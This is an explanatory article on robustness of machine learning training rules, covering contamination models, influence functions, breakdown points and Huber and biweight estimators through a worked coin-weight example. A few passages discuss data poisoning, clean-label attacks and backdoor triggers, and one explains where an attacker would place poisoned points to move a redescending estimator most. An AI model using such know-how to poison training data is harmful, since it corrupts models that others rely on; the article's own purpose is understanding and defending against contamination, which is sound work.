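# What robustness means for machine learning models: influence functions, breakdown points and ensembles

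## How a trained model depends on its data

In statistics and machine learning, a procedure is robust if its results change little when the assumptions behind it fail. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, sensibly restricted these failures to those "of a kind which occur in practice". One very common failure is bad data, meaning items that are mistakes, that come from somewhere other than the source under study, or that somebody planted.

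Robust statistics, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1960s, has two measures of how bad data affects a result. The influence function gives the effect of a very small amount of bad data, and the breakdown point gives the smallest share of bad data that can make the result worthless. Both measures are relevant to neural networks and other machine learning models, which are also computed from data, often more than anyone could read. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that attackers can manipulate even the internet data used to train large models.

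### A model as the output of a rule

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we can write as a vector $\theta$. A spam filter, for instance, takes in an email and returns a probability that it is spam. Training uses examples to choose $\theta$. An example $z$ is usually an input $x$ (the email) paired with a label $y$ (spam or not).

To choose a model's parameters $\theta$, training uses a loss $\ell(\theta, z)$, a number that is large when the model does badly on example $z$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples, from the population risk, which is the average loss over fresh examples from the same source. People care about the population risk, but a training algorithm can compute only the empirical risk.

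Many loss functions come from a likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which gives squared error when the errors are normally distributed.

The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. Training takes many small steps in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is low, a small change in the data can move the parameters a long way.

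An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions are combined by averaging or voting, usually in the hope of a better prediction than any single model gives.

The training procedure is itself a function: a dataset goes in and a parameter vector comes out. Write $F$ for the distribution of the data, that is, the possible examples together with their probabilities, and $T$ for the rule. Statisticians call such a rule an estimator. For training by loss minimisation,

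$$T(F) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim F}\,[\ell(\theta, z)],$$

the $\theta$ with the smallest average loss on examples from $F$. Nobody has $F$ itself. A dataset of $n$ examples stands in for it, as the distribution $\hat F$ that gives each example probability $1/n$, and the trained model is $T(\hat F)$. Breheny, in *Statistical functionals and influence functions*, calls this substitution the plug-in principle.

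For a neural network, the notation $T(F)$ is slightly oversimplified. Training starts from random parameters, takes the examples in random order and usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the loss has many minima. Two runs on the same dataset therefore give different models, so $T(F)$ is well defined only when the random choices are fixed.

### Eleven numbers

The mean and the median each estimate a single parameter $\theta$ by minimising an average loss over the data points $x$. The mean uses the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, and the median uses the absolute loss $|\theta - x|$.

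Eleven coins weigh 9.5, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 and 10.5 grams, so their mean and median are both 10.0. A clerk then enters the middle weight, 10.00, without its decimal point, and it becomes 1,000. The sum rises from 110 to 1,100 and the mean from 10 to 100, far above the weight of any of the coins. The median rises only to 10.1, because the wrong entry is now the largest value and the next weight up becomes the middle one. If the clerk had typed a million, the mean would be about 90,918 and the median still 10.1.

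This follows from the gradients. At $\theta = 10$ the squared loss has slope $\theta - x$, which is $-990$ for the bad entry and at most 0.5 in size for each of the others, so the bad entry outweighs the other ten combined. The absolute loss has slope $+1$ or $-1$ for every coin, depending only on whether the coin's value is below or above $\theta$.

### Contamination, by accident and by design

The standard description of bad data is a mixture:

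$$F_\varepsilon = (1 - \varepsilon)F + \varepsilon G.$$

Here $F$ is the distribution we want to learn about, $G$ is the distribution of the bad data, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad data, between 0 and 1. In the coin example, $F$ gives equal probability to the ten correct weights, $G$ puts all its probability on 1,000, and $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, or about 9%. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) describes the model as a fully specified majority component plus an unspecified minority component. The statistician leaves $G$ unspecified because a guarantee that holds for only one kind of error is of little use when the kind is unknown.

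A dataset could plausibly contain 9% wrong values. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected estimates of how often "gross errors" occur, meaning blunders such as misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes and measurements of the wrong population. A spot check of medical records in a clinic found 8–12%. In a study of seismogram readings, 5% were definitely gross errors and another 2% were suspected. One statistician considered anything from under 1% to 20% usual for industrial data, and described a set of about 3,000 points with no apparent errors as rather exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5–10% of values are usually wrong.

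An attacker can also contaminate the data deliberately, choosing $G$ with some knowledge of $T$ to change what a model learns. This is called poisoning. A glance at the data would reveal a coin of 1,000 grams, so a careful attacker picks examples that look ordinary but still change the model. NIST describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned examples. The attacker may want to damage the model's performance in general, cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

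What a method can achieve at a given $\varepsilon$ also depends on how much the adversary knows. In the mixture above, bad points are mixed with clean ones that are left unchanged. A stronger model lets the adversary inspect the whole clean sample and then replace any $\varepsilon$ share of it. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) compares both with a weak, "oblivious" adversary. For linear regression with a fixed share of bad data, no method converges to the right answer under the mixture or the stronger model, however large the sample. Under oblivious contamination, a method can converge even when most of the observations are outliers. A claim that a method "tolerates 10% bad data" is therefore incomplete without a description of the adversary, if there is one.

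### Tukey, Huber and Hampel

According to *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003), the word "robustness" seems to have entered the statistical literature in a 1953 article by Box on tests that compare variances. The problem took its modern form in 1960, when John Tukey, at Princeton, published a study of the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)N(0,1) + \varepsilon N(0,9)$. Most of the data follow a standard normal distribution, and a few values come from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the spread. This contamination is mild, and about two thirds of the stray values lie between −3 and 3, where they would not look suspicious.

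Tukey compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. On purely normal data the standard deviation is better. The mean deviation has 88% of its efficiency, so it needs about 14% more data for the same precision. Statisticians had treated that as settled since Ronald Fisher's work in 1920. But the mean deviation becomes better once contamination reaches 0.0018, or about two values in a thousand. (Tukey's paper gave 0.018, which Huber corrected.) Tukey also argued, in a passage that Stigler (2010) quotes, that going from normal to contaminated distributions covers a large part of the way to all smooth, nearly normal ones. This argument is a good part of the justification for basing so much theory on such a simple mixture.

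Peter Huber arrived at Berkeley in 1961 with a doctorate in pure mathematics and no training in statistics beyond a few books. The reprint collection in the department's coffee room held many of Tukey's unpublished papers, and in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) recalls profiting from them and struggling with their vocabulary. In a 1964 paper, Huber took the contamination model with a normal $F$ and an unknown $G$ and asked which estimator has the best worst case. The answer is an estimator between the mean and the median, which uses squared loss for small errors and absolute loss for large ones. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008), Huber was unsure whether this theory was "the real thing", but thought it had given robustness some respectability.

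Part of the doubt concerned sample size. The 1964 results describe very large samples, and Huber pointed out to Buja and Künsch that the meaning of 1% contamination depends on the size of the sample. A sample of 10 has a 90% chance of containing no bad values, while a sample of 1,000 contains about ten on average. The other weakness was the assumption that bad data fall symmetrically around the centre. Mistyped coins do not fall this way, and attackers can choose bad data that doesn't either. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) shows that with one-sided contamination neither the median nor Huber's estimator converges to the true centre. The shift from 10.0 to 10.1 is a small example of this error, which more data of the same quality would not remove.

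Frank Hampel, who finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 1968, introduced both the influence function and the breakdown point. Both concepts reflect a view of robust statistics that Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, traced to Huber's paper and called a "stability theory of statistical procedures". Just as an engineer asks whether a bridge stays up when the load differs slightly from the plan, a statistician asks whether $T(F_\varepsilon)$ stays near $T(F)$ when the data distribution changes slightly from $F$ to $F_\varepsilon$.

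### Three things called robustness

Machine learning mostly uses the word "robustness" differently from classical statistics. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines it as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input data. This definition does not cover changes in the training data. Other writers use the term more broadly. For example, *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) applies it to poisoned training data, inputs that people alter to fool a finished model, shifts between training and deployment, and the outliers of classical statistics. Poisoned data and outliers both belong to the contamination model, so these four topics reduce to three separate problems. A classifier for coins can show how they differ.

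Suppose the eleven coins are genuine, and eleven counterfeits weigh 7.5, 7.6 and so on up to 8.5 grams. The training rule takes the median of each group and sets a threshold halfway between the two medians, at 9.0 grams. Any heavier coin counts as genuine.

The median rule resists corrupted training data. When 1,000 replaces 10.0 in the training data, as before, the genuine median becomes 10.1, the threshold moves to 9.05, and the classifier still sorts every coin correctly. If the rule used means, the threshold would move to 54 and every genuine coin would fail.

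A counterfeiter can fool the model without changing its training data by gluing 1.1 grams of lead to an 8-gram fake, which then weighs 9.1 grams and passes. In machine learning, this is called an adversarial example, an input altered by a small change $\delta$, within an agreed size limit, that turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Medians don't help here, because the threshold was already right.

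The last problem is distribution shift. If the classifier moves to a branch whose scale reads 2 grams too low, every genuine coin will read between 7.5 and 8.5 grams and the classifier will reject them all, even though nobody has tampered with anything. Comparing each coin with a known genuine one on the same scale would correct this, because the error cancels. It would not stop the counterfeiter with the lead or fix a rule that averages mistyped weights.

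On clean data, the mean rule and the median rule produce the same classifier, with a threshold of 9.0, so they are equally exposed to lead and to faulty scales. However, only one of them is robust to the typing error. We can test a finished model for resistance to altered inputs or to a shift, but resistance to corrupted training data is a property of the rule $T$ that made the model, so assessing it requires asking what $T$ would have produced from other data.

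The remedies for contamination and shift can conflict. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, compare classical robust statistics with a method that guards against shift by training a model for the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the data. They attribute the difference to timing, since contamination happens before the fit and the statistician can try to undo it, whereas a shift happens afterwards and one can only prepare for it. Preparing for a shift means giving extra weight to the examples that the model fits badly, in case deployment brings more of them, while undoing contamination means giving those same examples less weight.

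For the eleven entries with the typing error, if the worst case can put all the weight on any one entry, the safest single guess is the midpoint of the extremes, 504.75. If the statistician can instead discard the one entry that fits worst, the guess becomes the mean of the other ten, 10.0. Which answer is right depends on whether 1,000 is a mistake or a rare coin that really weighs a kilogram, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone. Hampel conceded that someone who wants the average income of a population cannot throw out the rich as errors.

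A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. Backdoors count here as corrupted training data because the trigger does nothing unless the model has learned to respond to it. From here on, "robust" means only robust to corrupted training data.

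## The influence function and the effect of a little contamination

The simplest way to test a training rule is to give it one extra example. Suppose the clerk weighs a twelfth coin and records it as 1,000 grams. Adding this entry to the eleven correct weights raises the mean from 10 to 92.5 and the median from 10 to 10.05. If the clerk had written 10.2 instead, the mean would have risen by less than 0.02 and the median by the same 0.05. The median therefore reacts more than the mean to an ordinary weight and far less to an absurd one.

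Sample size matters too, because one coin among a thousand affects the estimate less than one among twelve. The influence function removes the effect of sample size by measuring how far the estimate moves per unit of contamination when the contamination is very small.

### A slope at zero contamination

In the contamination mixture, let the bad distribution $G$ put all its probability on a single point $x$. Statisticians write this distribution as $\delta_x$, so the mixture becomes $F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\delta_x$. As $\varepsilon$ rises from 0, the estimate $T(F_\varepsilon)$ traces a curve that starts at the clean answer $T(F)$. The influence function is the slope of this curve at its start:

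$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described this slope as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". A functional is a function whose input is a whole distribution. Each $x$ has its own curve, so the slope is a function of $x$.

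Fisher and Kennedy (2019), in *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*, draw the estimate as a curve along a path between two distributions, with a tangent line as its approximation. Here the tangent at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$T(F_\varepsilon) \approx T(F) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F),$$

and the gap between the line and the curve is the remainder. Adding one point to a sample of $n$ gives that point a share of $1/(n+1)$, so the estimate moves by about $\mathrm{IF}(x)/n$ when $n$ is large.

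We can also start from the observed movement and multiply it by $n+1$. Nagy (2025) calls the result the sensitivity curve in *Robust Statistical Methods*, and under reasonable conditions it approaches the influence function as the sample grows. For the twelfth coin at 1,000 grams, the curve's value is $12 \times 82.5 = 990$ for the mean and $12 \times 0.05 = 0.6$ for the median.

### The mean and the median

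If $F$ has mean $\mu$, the mean of the mixture is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x = \mu + \varepsilon(x - \mu).$$

The curve is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{IF}(x) = x - \mu$. For the bad coin this is $1{,}000 - 10 = 990$, the same as the value above. The influence is finite at every $x$ but has no upper limit, so anyone who can choose $x$ freely can move the mean as far as they like by contaminating any nonzero share of the data.

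The variance is even more sensitive to outliers. Nagy derives its influence function as $(x-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the clean data. A point ten standard deviations from the mean has an influence of $99\sigma^2$, and doubling that distance roughly quadruples the influence. A point at the mean has negative influence because adding it makes the data less spread out.

For the median, suppose that $F$ has density $f$ and median $m$, and put the bad point somewhere above $m$. Below the bad point, the mixture has only the clean data, scaled down by $1-\varepsilon$. The new median $m_\varepsilon$ must have half the total probability below it, so

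$$(1-\varepsilon)F(m_\varepsilon) = \tfrac12, \qquad F(m_\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability of a value up to $t$. The median has to move up past an extra $\varepsilon/2$ of the clean probability. Near $m$, each unit of distance contains about $f(m)$ of probability, so the distance is $\varepsilon/(2f(m))$. A bad point below $m$ has the opposite effect, which gives

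$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x-m)}{2f(m)}.$$

The median's influence function is a step function, so a bad point's influence depends on which side of the median $m$ it falls on, not on how far away it is. For a standard normal distribution, the density at the median, $f(0)$, is about 0.399, and the influence is about −1.25 below the median and +1.25 above it.

### Any estimator that minimises a loss

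An M-estimator, short for "maximum likelihood type" estimator, is one that minimises an average loss. One formula gives the influence function of every M-estimator, including the mean and the median.

Let $\psi(x, \theta)$ be the negative of the slope of the loss at example $x$, which is the direction and strength with which that example pulls on the estimate. It is $x - \theta$ for the squared loss and $+1$ or $-1$ for the absolute loss. On clean data the pulls cancel at the estimate, so $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim F}[\psi(z,\theta)] = 0$. After contamination, the new estimate $\theta_\varepsilon$ satisfies

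$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim F}[\psi(z,\theta_\varepsilon)] + \varepsilon\,\psi(x,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Let $H$ be the second derivative of the average clean loss at $\theta$, in other words its curvature. Moving the estimate from $\theta$ to $\theta_\varepsilon$ changes the average pull of the clean data from zero to about $-H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta)$, which resists the move. The bad point contributes about $\varepsilon\psi(x,\theta)$, and the terms left out are of order $\varepsilon^2$. The two pulls balance when $H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta) = \varepsilon\psi(x,\theta)$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and by $H$ gives

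$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = H^{-1}\psi(x,\theta), \qquad H = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim F}\!\left[\frac{\partial\psi(z,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

With many parameters, the formula is the same, but $\psi$ is a vector and $H$ is the Hessian matrix of the average loss. $H$ must be invertible, so the loss must not be flat in any direction at the estimate.

For the mean, $H = 1$ and the formula gives $x - \mu$. For the median, the absolute loss has a corner where its slope jumps, so Nagy averages first and then differentiates. The average pull on a candidate $\theta$ is the share of data above it minus the share below, $1 - 2F(\theta)$. This falls at rate $2f(m)$ at the median, so $H = 2f(m)$, which agrees with the step found above.

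According to the formula, a bad example can have a large influence either because $\psi$ is large at that example or because the clean data only weakly constrain the estimate. Robust statistics has mostly worked on the first cause, because the statistician controls $\psi$ through the choice of loss.

### Limiting the pull

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest influence that any single point can have,

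$$\gamma^*(T, F) = \sup_x |\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F)|,$$

and an estimator has bounded influence if this number is finite. For standard normal data the gross-error sensitivity of the median is 1.25, while that of the mean is infinite. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) relates the measure to algorithmic stability, which describes how much a procedure's output changes when its data change slightly.

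To a first approximation, a group of bad points moves the estimate by $\varepsilon$ times the average of their influences. An attacker therefore gains nothing by spreading the bad points out, and putting them all at the worst $x$ shifts the estimate by about $\varepsilon\gamma^*$. For the median of standard normal data with 5% contamination, this approximation gives a shift of about 0.063 standard deviations, and the exact worst case is 0.066.

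For estimating a centre, the pull depends only on the residual $r = x - \theta$, the distance from the estimate to the point. The squared loss has $\psi(r) = r$, which grows for ever. Huber's estimator from 1964 stops the growth at a chosen distance $k$:

$$\psi_k(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r| \le k,\\ k\operatorname{sign}(r) & \text{if } |r| > k.\end{cases}$$

Points within $k$ of the centre affect the estimator as they affect the mean, and every point farther away counts as if its distance were $k$. The estimator approaches the median as $k$ shrinks to zero and the mean as $k$ grows.

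A redescending loss makes the pull fall again as the residual grows. The best known is Tukey's biweight:

$$\psi_c(r) = \begin{cases} r\left(1 - (r/c)^2\right)^2 & \text{if } |r| \le c,\\ 0 & \text{if } |r| > c.\end{cases}$$

For small residuals, this is close to $r$. It peaks at $r = c/\sqrt5$ and then declines, and points with residuals beyond $c$ have no effect.

The cut-offs $k$ and $c$ are usually multiples of the spread of the data, commonly $k = 1.345$ and $c = 4.685$ standard deviations. For the eleven coin entries in which 1,000 replaced 10.0, the mean was 100 and the median 10.1. If the statistician knows that correct weights have a standard deviation of about 0.32 grams, Huber's estimate is 10.06. The biweight ignores the bad entry and gives exactly 10.0.

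Someone who did not know the spread might use the standard deviation of the same eleven entries. The typing error raises that standard deviation to about 285 grams, which makes $k$ 383 grams and Huber's estimate 48 grams. A robust estimate of the centre therefore needs a robust estimate of the spread, such as the median distance from the median.

The biweight's loss can also have several minima, because it levels off far from the centre. In the coin example, 1,000 grams is one of these minima. At that value the bad entry has a residual of zero, and the ten good ones are too far away to have any influence. A search that starts from the mean of 100 does not move, since every entry is out of range. Starting from the median avoids both problems here. Huber's loss, like the squared loss, is convex, so it has no separate local minima where a search could get stuck.

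### The price on clean data

The influence function also gives the precision of an estimator when nothing is wrong. Under suitable conditions, the error of an estimate from $n$ clean points is approximately the average of their influences,

$$T(\hat F) - T(F) \approx \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IF}(x_i; T, F),$$

so its variance is about $\mathbb{E}_F[\mathrm{IF}(x)^2]/n$. For the mean of standard normal data this is $1/n$. The median's influence is $\pm1.25$ everywhere, and its square is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. The efficiency of the median, the ratio of the two variances, is $2/\pi \approx 64\%$. It needs about 57% more data than the mean for the same precision.

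The median loses efficiency because most clean points lie near the centre, where they have little influence on the mean but full influence on the median. Huber's estimator treats these points as the mean does and limits the influence of only the distant ones. On standard normal data, its $H$ is the probability of a residual within $k$, which is about 0.821 for $k = 1.345$. Its gross-error sensitivity is then $1.345/0.821 \approx 1.64$, and its efficiency is 95%. The same calculation for other estimators gives the following values.

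| Estimator | Efficiency on normal data | Gross-error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | no limit |
| Huber, $k = 2$ | 99% | 2.10 |
| Huber, $k = 1.345$ | 95% | 1.64 |
| Biweight, $c = 4.685$ | 95% | 1.77 |
| Huber, $k = 1$ | 90% | 1.46 |
| Huber, $k = 0.5$ | 79% | 1.31 |
| Median | 64% | 1.25 |

A small loss of efficiency gives most of the protection. Giving up 1% of efficiency lowers the worst influence from infinity to 2.10, whereas going from $k = 1.345$ to the median gives up another 31 percentage points and lowers it only from 1.64 to 1.25.

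At the same efficiency, the biweight has a slightly higher gross-error sensitivity than Huber's estimator, even though it discards extreme points. A contaminating point affects the biweight most when it lies about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre. About 4% of clean normal data lie further out than that, so an attacker could place poisoned points there without making them conspicuous. A redescending loss therefore works very well against large accidental errors, such as misplaced decimal points, but less well against an attacker who knows which loss is being used.

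The mean is more precise than the median on clean data, but even mild contamination can reverse this. In Tukey's mixture, where the stray values have three times the normal spread, Nagy finds that the median becomes more precise once they make up about 10% of the data. With five times the spread, the threshold falls below 3%. At 10% contamination in Tukey's mixture, the mean and the median both have a variance of about $1.80/n$, while Huber's estimator with $k = 1.345$ has a lower variance of about $1.30/n$.

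Hampel turned the trade-off into an optimisation problem: among the M-estimators that give the right answer on clean data and keep the gross-error sensitivity below a chosen ceiling, find the one with the smallest variance on clean data. *Optimal robust estimators for families of distributions on the integers* (2019) describes the solution, which takes the pull that maximum likelihood would use, subtracts a constant and cuts the result off at a fixed size. The constant keeps the estimate correct when the clean distribution is lopsided. For the centre of a normal distribution the constant is zero, and the solution is Huber's estimator, which Huber had reached by a different argument. The reverse problem, finding the smallest gross-error sensitivity for a given variance, has a solution of the same form. In the normal case the ceiling cannot be below 1.25, the gross-error sensitivity of the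 median, because no M-estimator of the centre has a smaller one.

These results depend on how sensitivity is defined. The median's influence jumps from $-1.25$ to $+1.25$ at the centre, so moving a point slightly across it has a disproportionately large effect. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger-Kantorovich geometry* (2026) studies Huber's estimators under another definition and finds the opposite order, with sensitivity tending to 1 as the estimator approaches the mean and growing without limit as it approaches the median. An estimator that resists a few extreme values can still be sensitive to small changes in many ordinary ones.

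### The median of two clusters

Bounding $\psi$ limits how hard a bad example can pull on the estimate, but it doesn't strengthen the clean data's resistance to that pull. When that resistance is weak, a bad example can have a very large influence even on the median, where its pull is never more than 1 in size.

Suppose one pile holds the eleven genuine coins, from 9.5 to 10.5 grams, and the eleven counterfeits, from 7.5 to 8.5 grams. The mean and the median are both 9.0 grams, half a gram from the nearest coin. Adding one genuine coin of 10 grams raises the mean by 0.04 grams, but the median jumps to 9.5 because the middle coin is now the lightest genuine one. Adding a counterfeit instead would lower the median to 8.5. If the pile held 1,100 coins of each kind with the same gap between them, one extra coin would still move the median by half a gram. Since one coin is a smaller fraction of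 a larger pile, the median's movement per unit of contamination grows without limit as the sample grows, as $1/(2f(m))$ implies when $f(m)$ is zero.

Nagy considers a distribution with half its probability spread evenly over $[-2,-1]$ and half over $[1,2]$. Any number from $-1$ to $1$ is a median. A clean sample with an odd number of points has its median in whichever interval contains more of them, and as the sample grows the median keeps switching between the two intervals. Nagy also proves that a location M-estimator whose $\psi$ never decreases responds continuously to small changes in the distribution exactly when $\psi$ is bounded and the estimate is unique. The median's $\psi$ is bounded, but the median of this distribution is not unique, so it does not respond continuously here.

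Real clusters usually have a few points between them. Suppose half the data come from a normal distribution centred at $-3$ and half from one centred at $3$, both with standard deviation 1. The density at the median, 0, is only 0.0044, so a point on either side has an influence of about 113 on the median. If 1% of the data are bad and sit at 3, in the middle of the right-hand cluster, the median moves by 0.68 and the mean by 0.03, so the mean is more robust to this kind of contamination.

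Bad data can move the median arbitrarily far only if they make up at least half of the sample, whatever the density at the median. The table below compares the shift that the influence function predicts, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{IF}(x)$, with the actual shift of the median when the bad data lie far to the right.

| Share of bad data | One normal cluster: predicted | actual | Two clusters: predicted | actual |
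|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 1.78 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 45 | 3.43 |
| 49% | 0.61 | 2.06 | 55 | 4.76 |
| 50% | 0.63 | no limit | 56 | no limit |

For the single cluster, the prediction is excellent up to about 10% contamination and then much too low, because the median moves into the tail of the clean data, where the density is small. With two clusters, the prediction is already too high at 1% contamination, because the median soon leaves the empty middle and reaches the right-hand cluster, where the density is much higher and additional contamination moves the median far less.

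The derivative at zero describes only how the estimate begins to change as contamination is added. Fisher and Kennedy similarly note that when the influence function is used to correct an estimate, ignoring the remainder can make the corrected estimate worse than the original in small samples. Bounding the effect of a finite share of bad data requires the derivative at every contamination level up to that share. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) proves such a bound for M-estimators with bounded $\psi$ and some smoothness. If a share $\rho$ of the data moves to a single point, the estimate's shift per unit of contamination is at most twice the largest gross-error sensitivity at any contamination level from 0 to $\rho$.

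For the median of one normal cluster, the slope is 1.25 at zero contamination and 5.6 at 40%, and it grows without limit as the contaminated share approaches one half. One half is the median's breakdown point for both one cluster and two, and it can't be worked out from the influence, which is 1.25 for one cluster and 113 for two.

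## The breakdown point and the share of bad data an estimator survives

The influence function gives a tangent line but does not show how far from clean data that line remains a good approximation. Hampel introduced the breakdown point to provide that distance. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled that the simplest candidate was the distance to the nearest "pole", the lowest level of contamination at which the estimate can become infinite.

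### Definitions for a distribution and for a dataset

For a data distribution $F$ and an estimator $T$, the breakdown point under the contamination mixture is

$$\varepsilon^*(T,F) = \inf\Big\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_G \big|T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon G\big) - T(F)\big| = \infty\Big\}.$$

The supremum runs over every possible distribution $G$ of bad data, so this is a worst-case measure.

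Hampel's original definition allows every distribution within Prohorov distance $\varepsilon$ of $F$. Roughly, two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other if we can turn one into the other by moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability any distance and the rest by no more than $\varepsilon$. This covers rounding as well as gross errors. Hampel considered the mixture too narrow in theory but thought it captured the most important departures from the model.

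Both definitions are asymptotic, which means that they describe infinitely large samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber gave two versions for a dataset $X$ of $n$ points. In one, the adversary replaces $m$ of the points with arbitrary values, which gives a dataset $X_m$. In the other, the adversary adds a set $Y_m$ of $m$ arbitrary points and leaves the original ones alone:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rep}} = \min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n} : \sup_{X_m}|T(X_m) - T(X)| = \infty\Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{add}} = \min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n+m} : \sup_{Y_m}|T(X\cup Y_m) - T(X)| = \infty\Big\}.$$

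The eleven correct coin weights range from 9.5 to 10.5 grams. A single bad entry can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/11 if the bad entry replaces a correct weight and 1/12 if it is added to the eleven.

The median is the sixth of the eleven sorted values. If the clerk replaces the five lightest weights with 1,000, the six correct weights that remain are the lowest values, so the median is the heaviest of them, 10.5. A sixth replacement makes the median 1,000. If the clerk instead adds entries of 1,000 to the original eleven, the median is still 10.5 after ten additions, and the eleventh raises it to about 505, halfway between 10.5 and 1,000.

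A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. With 20% trimming, rounded down, it drops two coins at each end and averages the middle seven. Replacing the two lightest weights with 1,000 raises this average only from 10.0 to 10.2. Replacing the three lightest raises it to about 152, because the trimming removes only two of the three bad values.

| Estimator | By replacement | By addition | Very large samples |
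|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/11 (9%) | 1/12 (8%) | 0% |
| 20% trimmed mean | 3/11 (27%) | 3/14 (21%) | 20% |
| Median | 6/11 (55%) | 11/22 (50%) | 50% |

Some authors report the largest harmless share of bad data instead of the smallest harmful one. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) gives 0 for the mean and $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor / n$ for the median, which is 5/11 here.

### The ceiling of one half

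Suppose every coin gains $c$ grams. We would expect an estimate of the centre to rise by $c$ too:

$$T(x_1 + c, \dots, x_n + c) = T(x_1, \dots, x_n) + c.$$

This property is called translation equivariance, and no estimator that has it can have a breakdown point much above one half. Oja (2005), another discussion with the same title as Hampel's, gives a very short proof.

Let $n = 2k$. Adding $c$ to the first $k$ points of $X$ gives a dataset $A$, and subtracting $c$ from the other $k$ points of $X$ gives a dataset $B$. Every point of $A$ is $c$ higher than the matching point of $B$, so $T(A) = T(B) + c$. $A$ and $B$ each differ from $X$ in only $k$ points. If replacing $k$ points could never move the estimate more than some distance $M$ from $T(X)$, $T(A)$ and $T(B)$ would be at most $2M$ apart. Any $c$ larger than $2M$ contradicts this, so replacing half the points can move the estimate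 without limit.

Suppose five coins are recorded near 10 grams and five near 1,010 grams. The numbers alone don't show which group is genuine. For odd $n$, the same argument applies if we shift either $(n+1)/2$ points one way or the remaining points the opposite way, and the ceiling on the breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$. For eleven coins this is 6/11, which the median attains.

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that M-estimators with a symmetric loss and a bounded pull that never decreases also have a breakdown point of one half. For redescending estimators with a bounded loss, the breakdown point depends on the data. The biweight's usual cut-off is about 1.48 grams for these coins, and we can scale its loss so that each entry beyond the cut-off adds 1. After ten extra entries of 1,000, an estimate of 10.0 grams has a total loss of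 about 11.4, of which the bad entries contribute 10. An estimate of 1,000 grams has a total loss of only 11, one for each correct weight. The loss is therefore smallest at 1,000 grams, and the biweight breaks down one entry sooner than the median.

However, this attack works only if the bad entries have similar values. If they were 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, the biweight would stay at 10.0 even with a hundred of them, while the median would break down at the eleventh. Tyler (2005), in a further discussion of the same paper, notes more generally that bad data can break a redescending estimator only by forming a relatively compact cluster. The breakdown point does not reflect this difference between scattered and clustered errors, because it is defined by the most harmful arrangement.

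### Estimators that ignore the data

An estimator that returns 10 grams whatever the scale reads can never go to infinity, so its breakdown point is 1. The ceiling doesn't apply to it because it isn't equivariant. Davies and Gather reported in *Breakdown and groups* (2005) that they knew of no case where anyone had shown a ceiling below 1 for reasonable estimators without using equivariance.

Their examples include estimators that do use the data. One computes an ordinary least squares estimate and then clips it to the range from $-n$ to $n$. The clipping makes no difference in large clean samples, so the estimate still converges to the right answer, but no contamination can push it outside that range. Clipping can also be good practice, for example when someone knows that the coins weigh between 5 and 15 grams and keeps the estimate within those limits.

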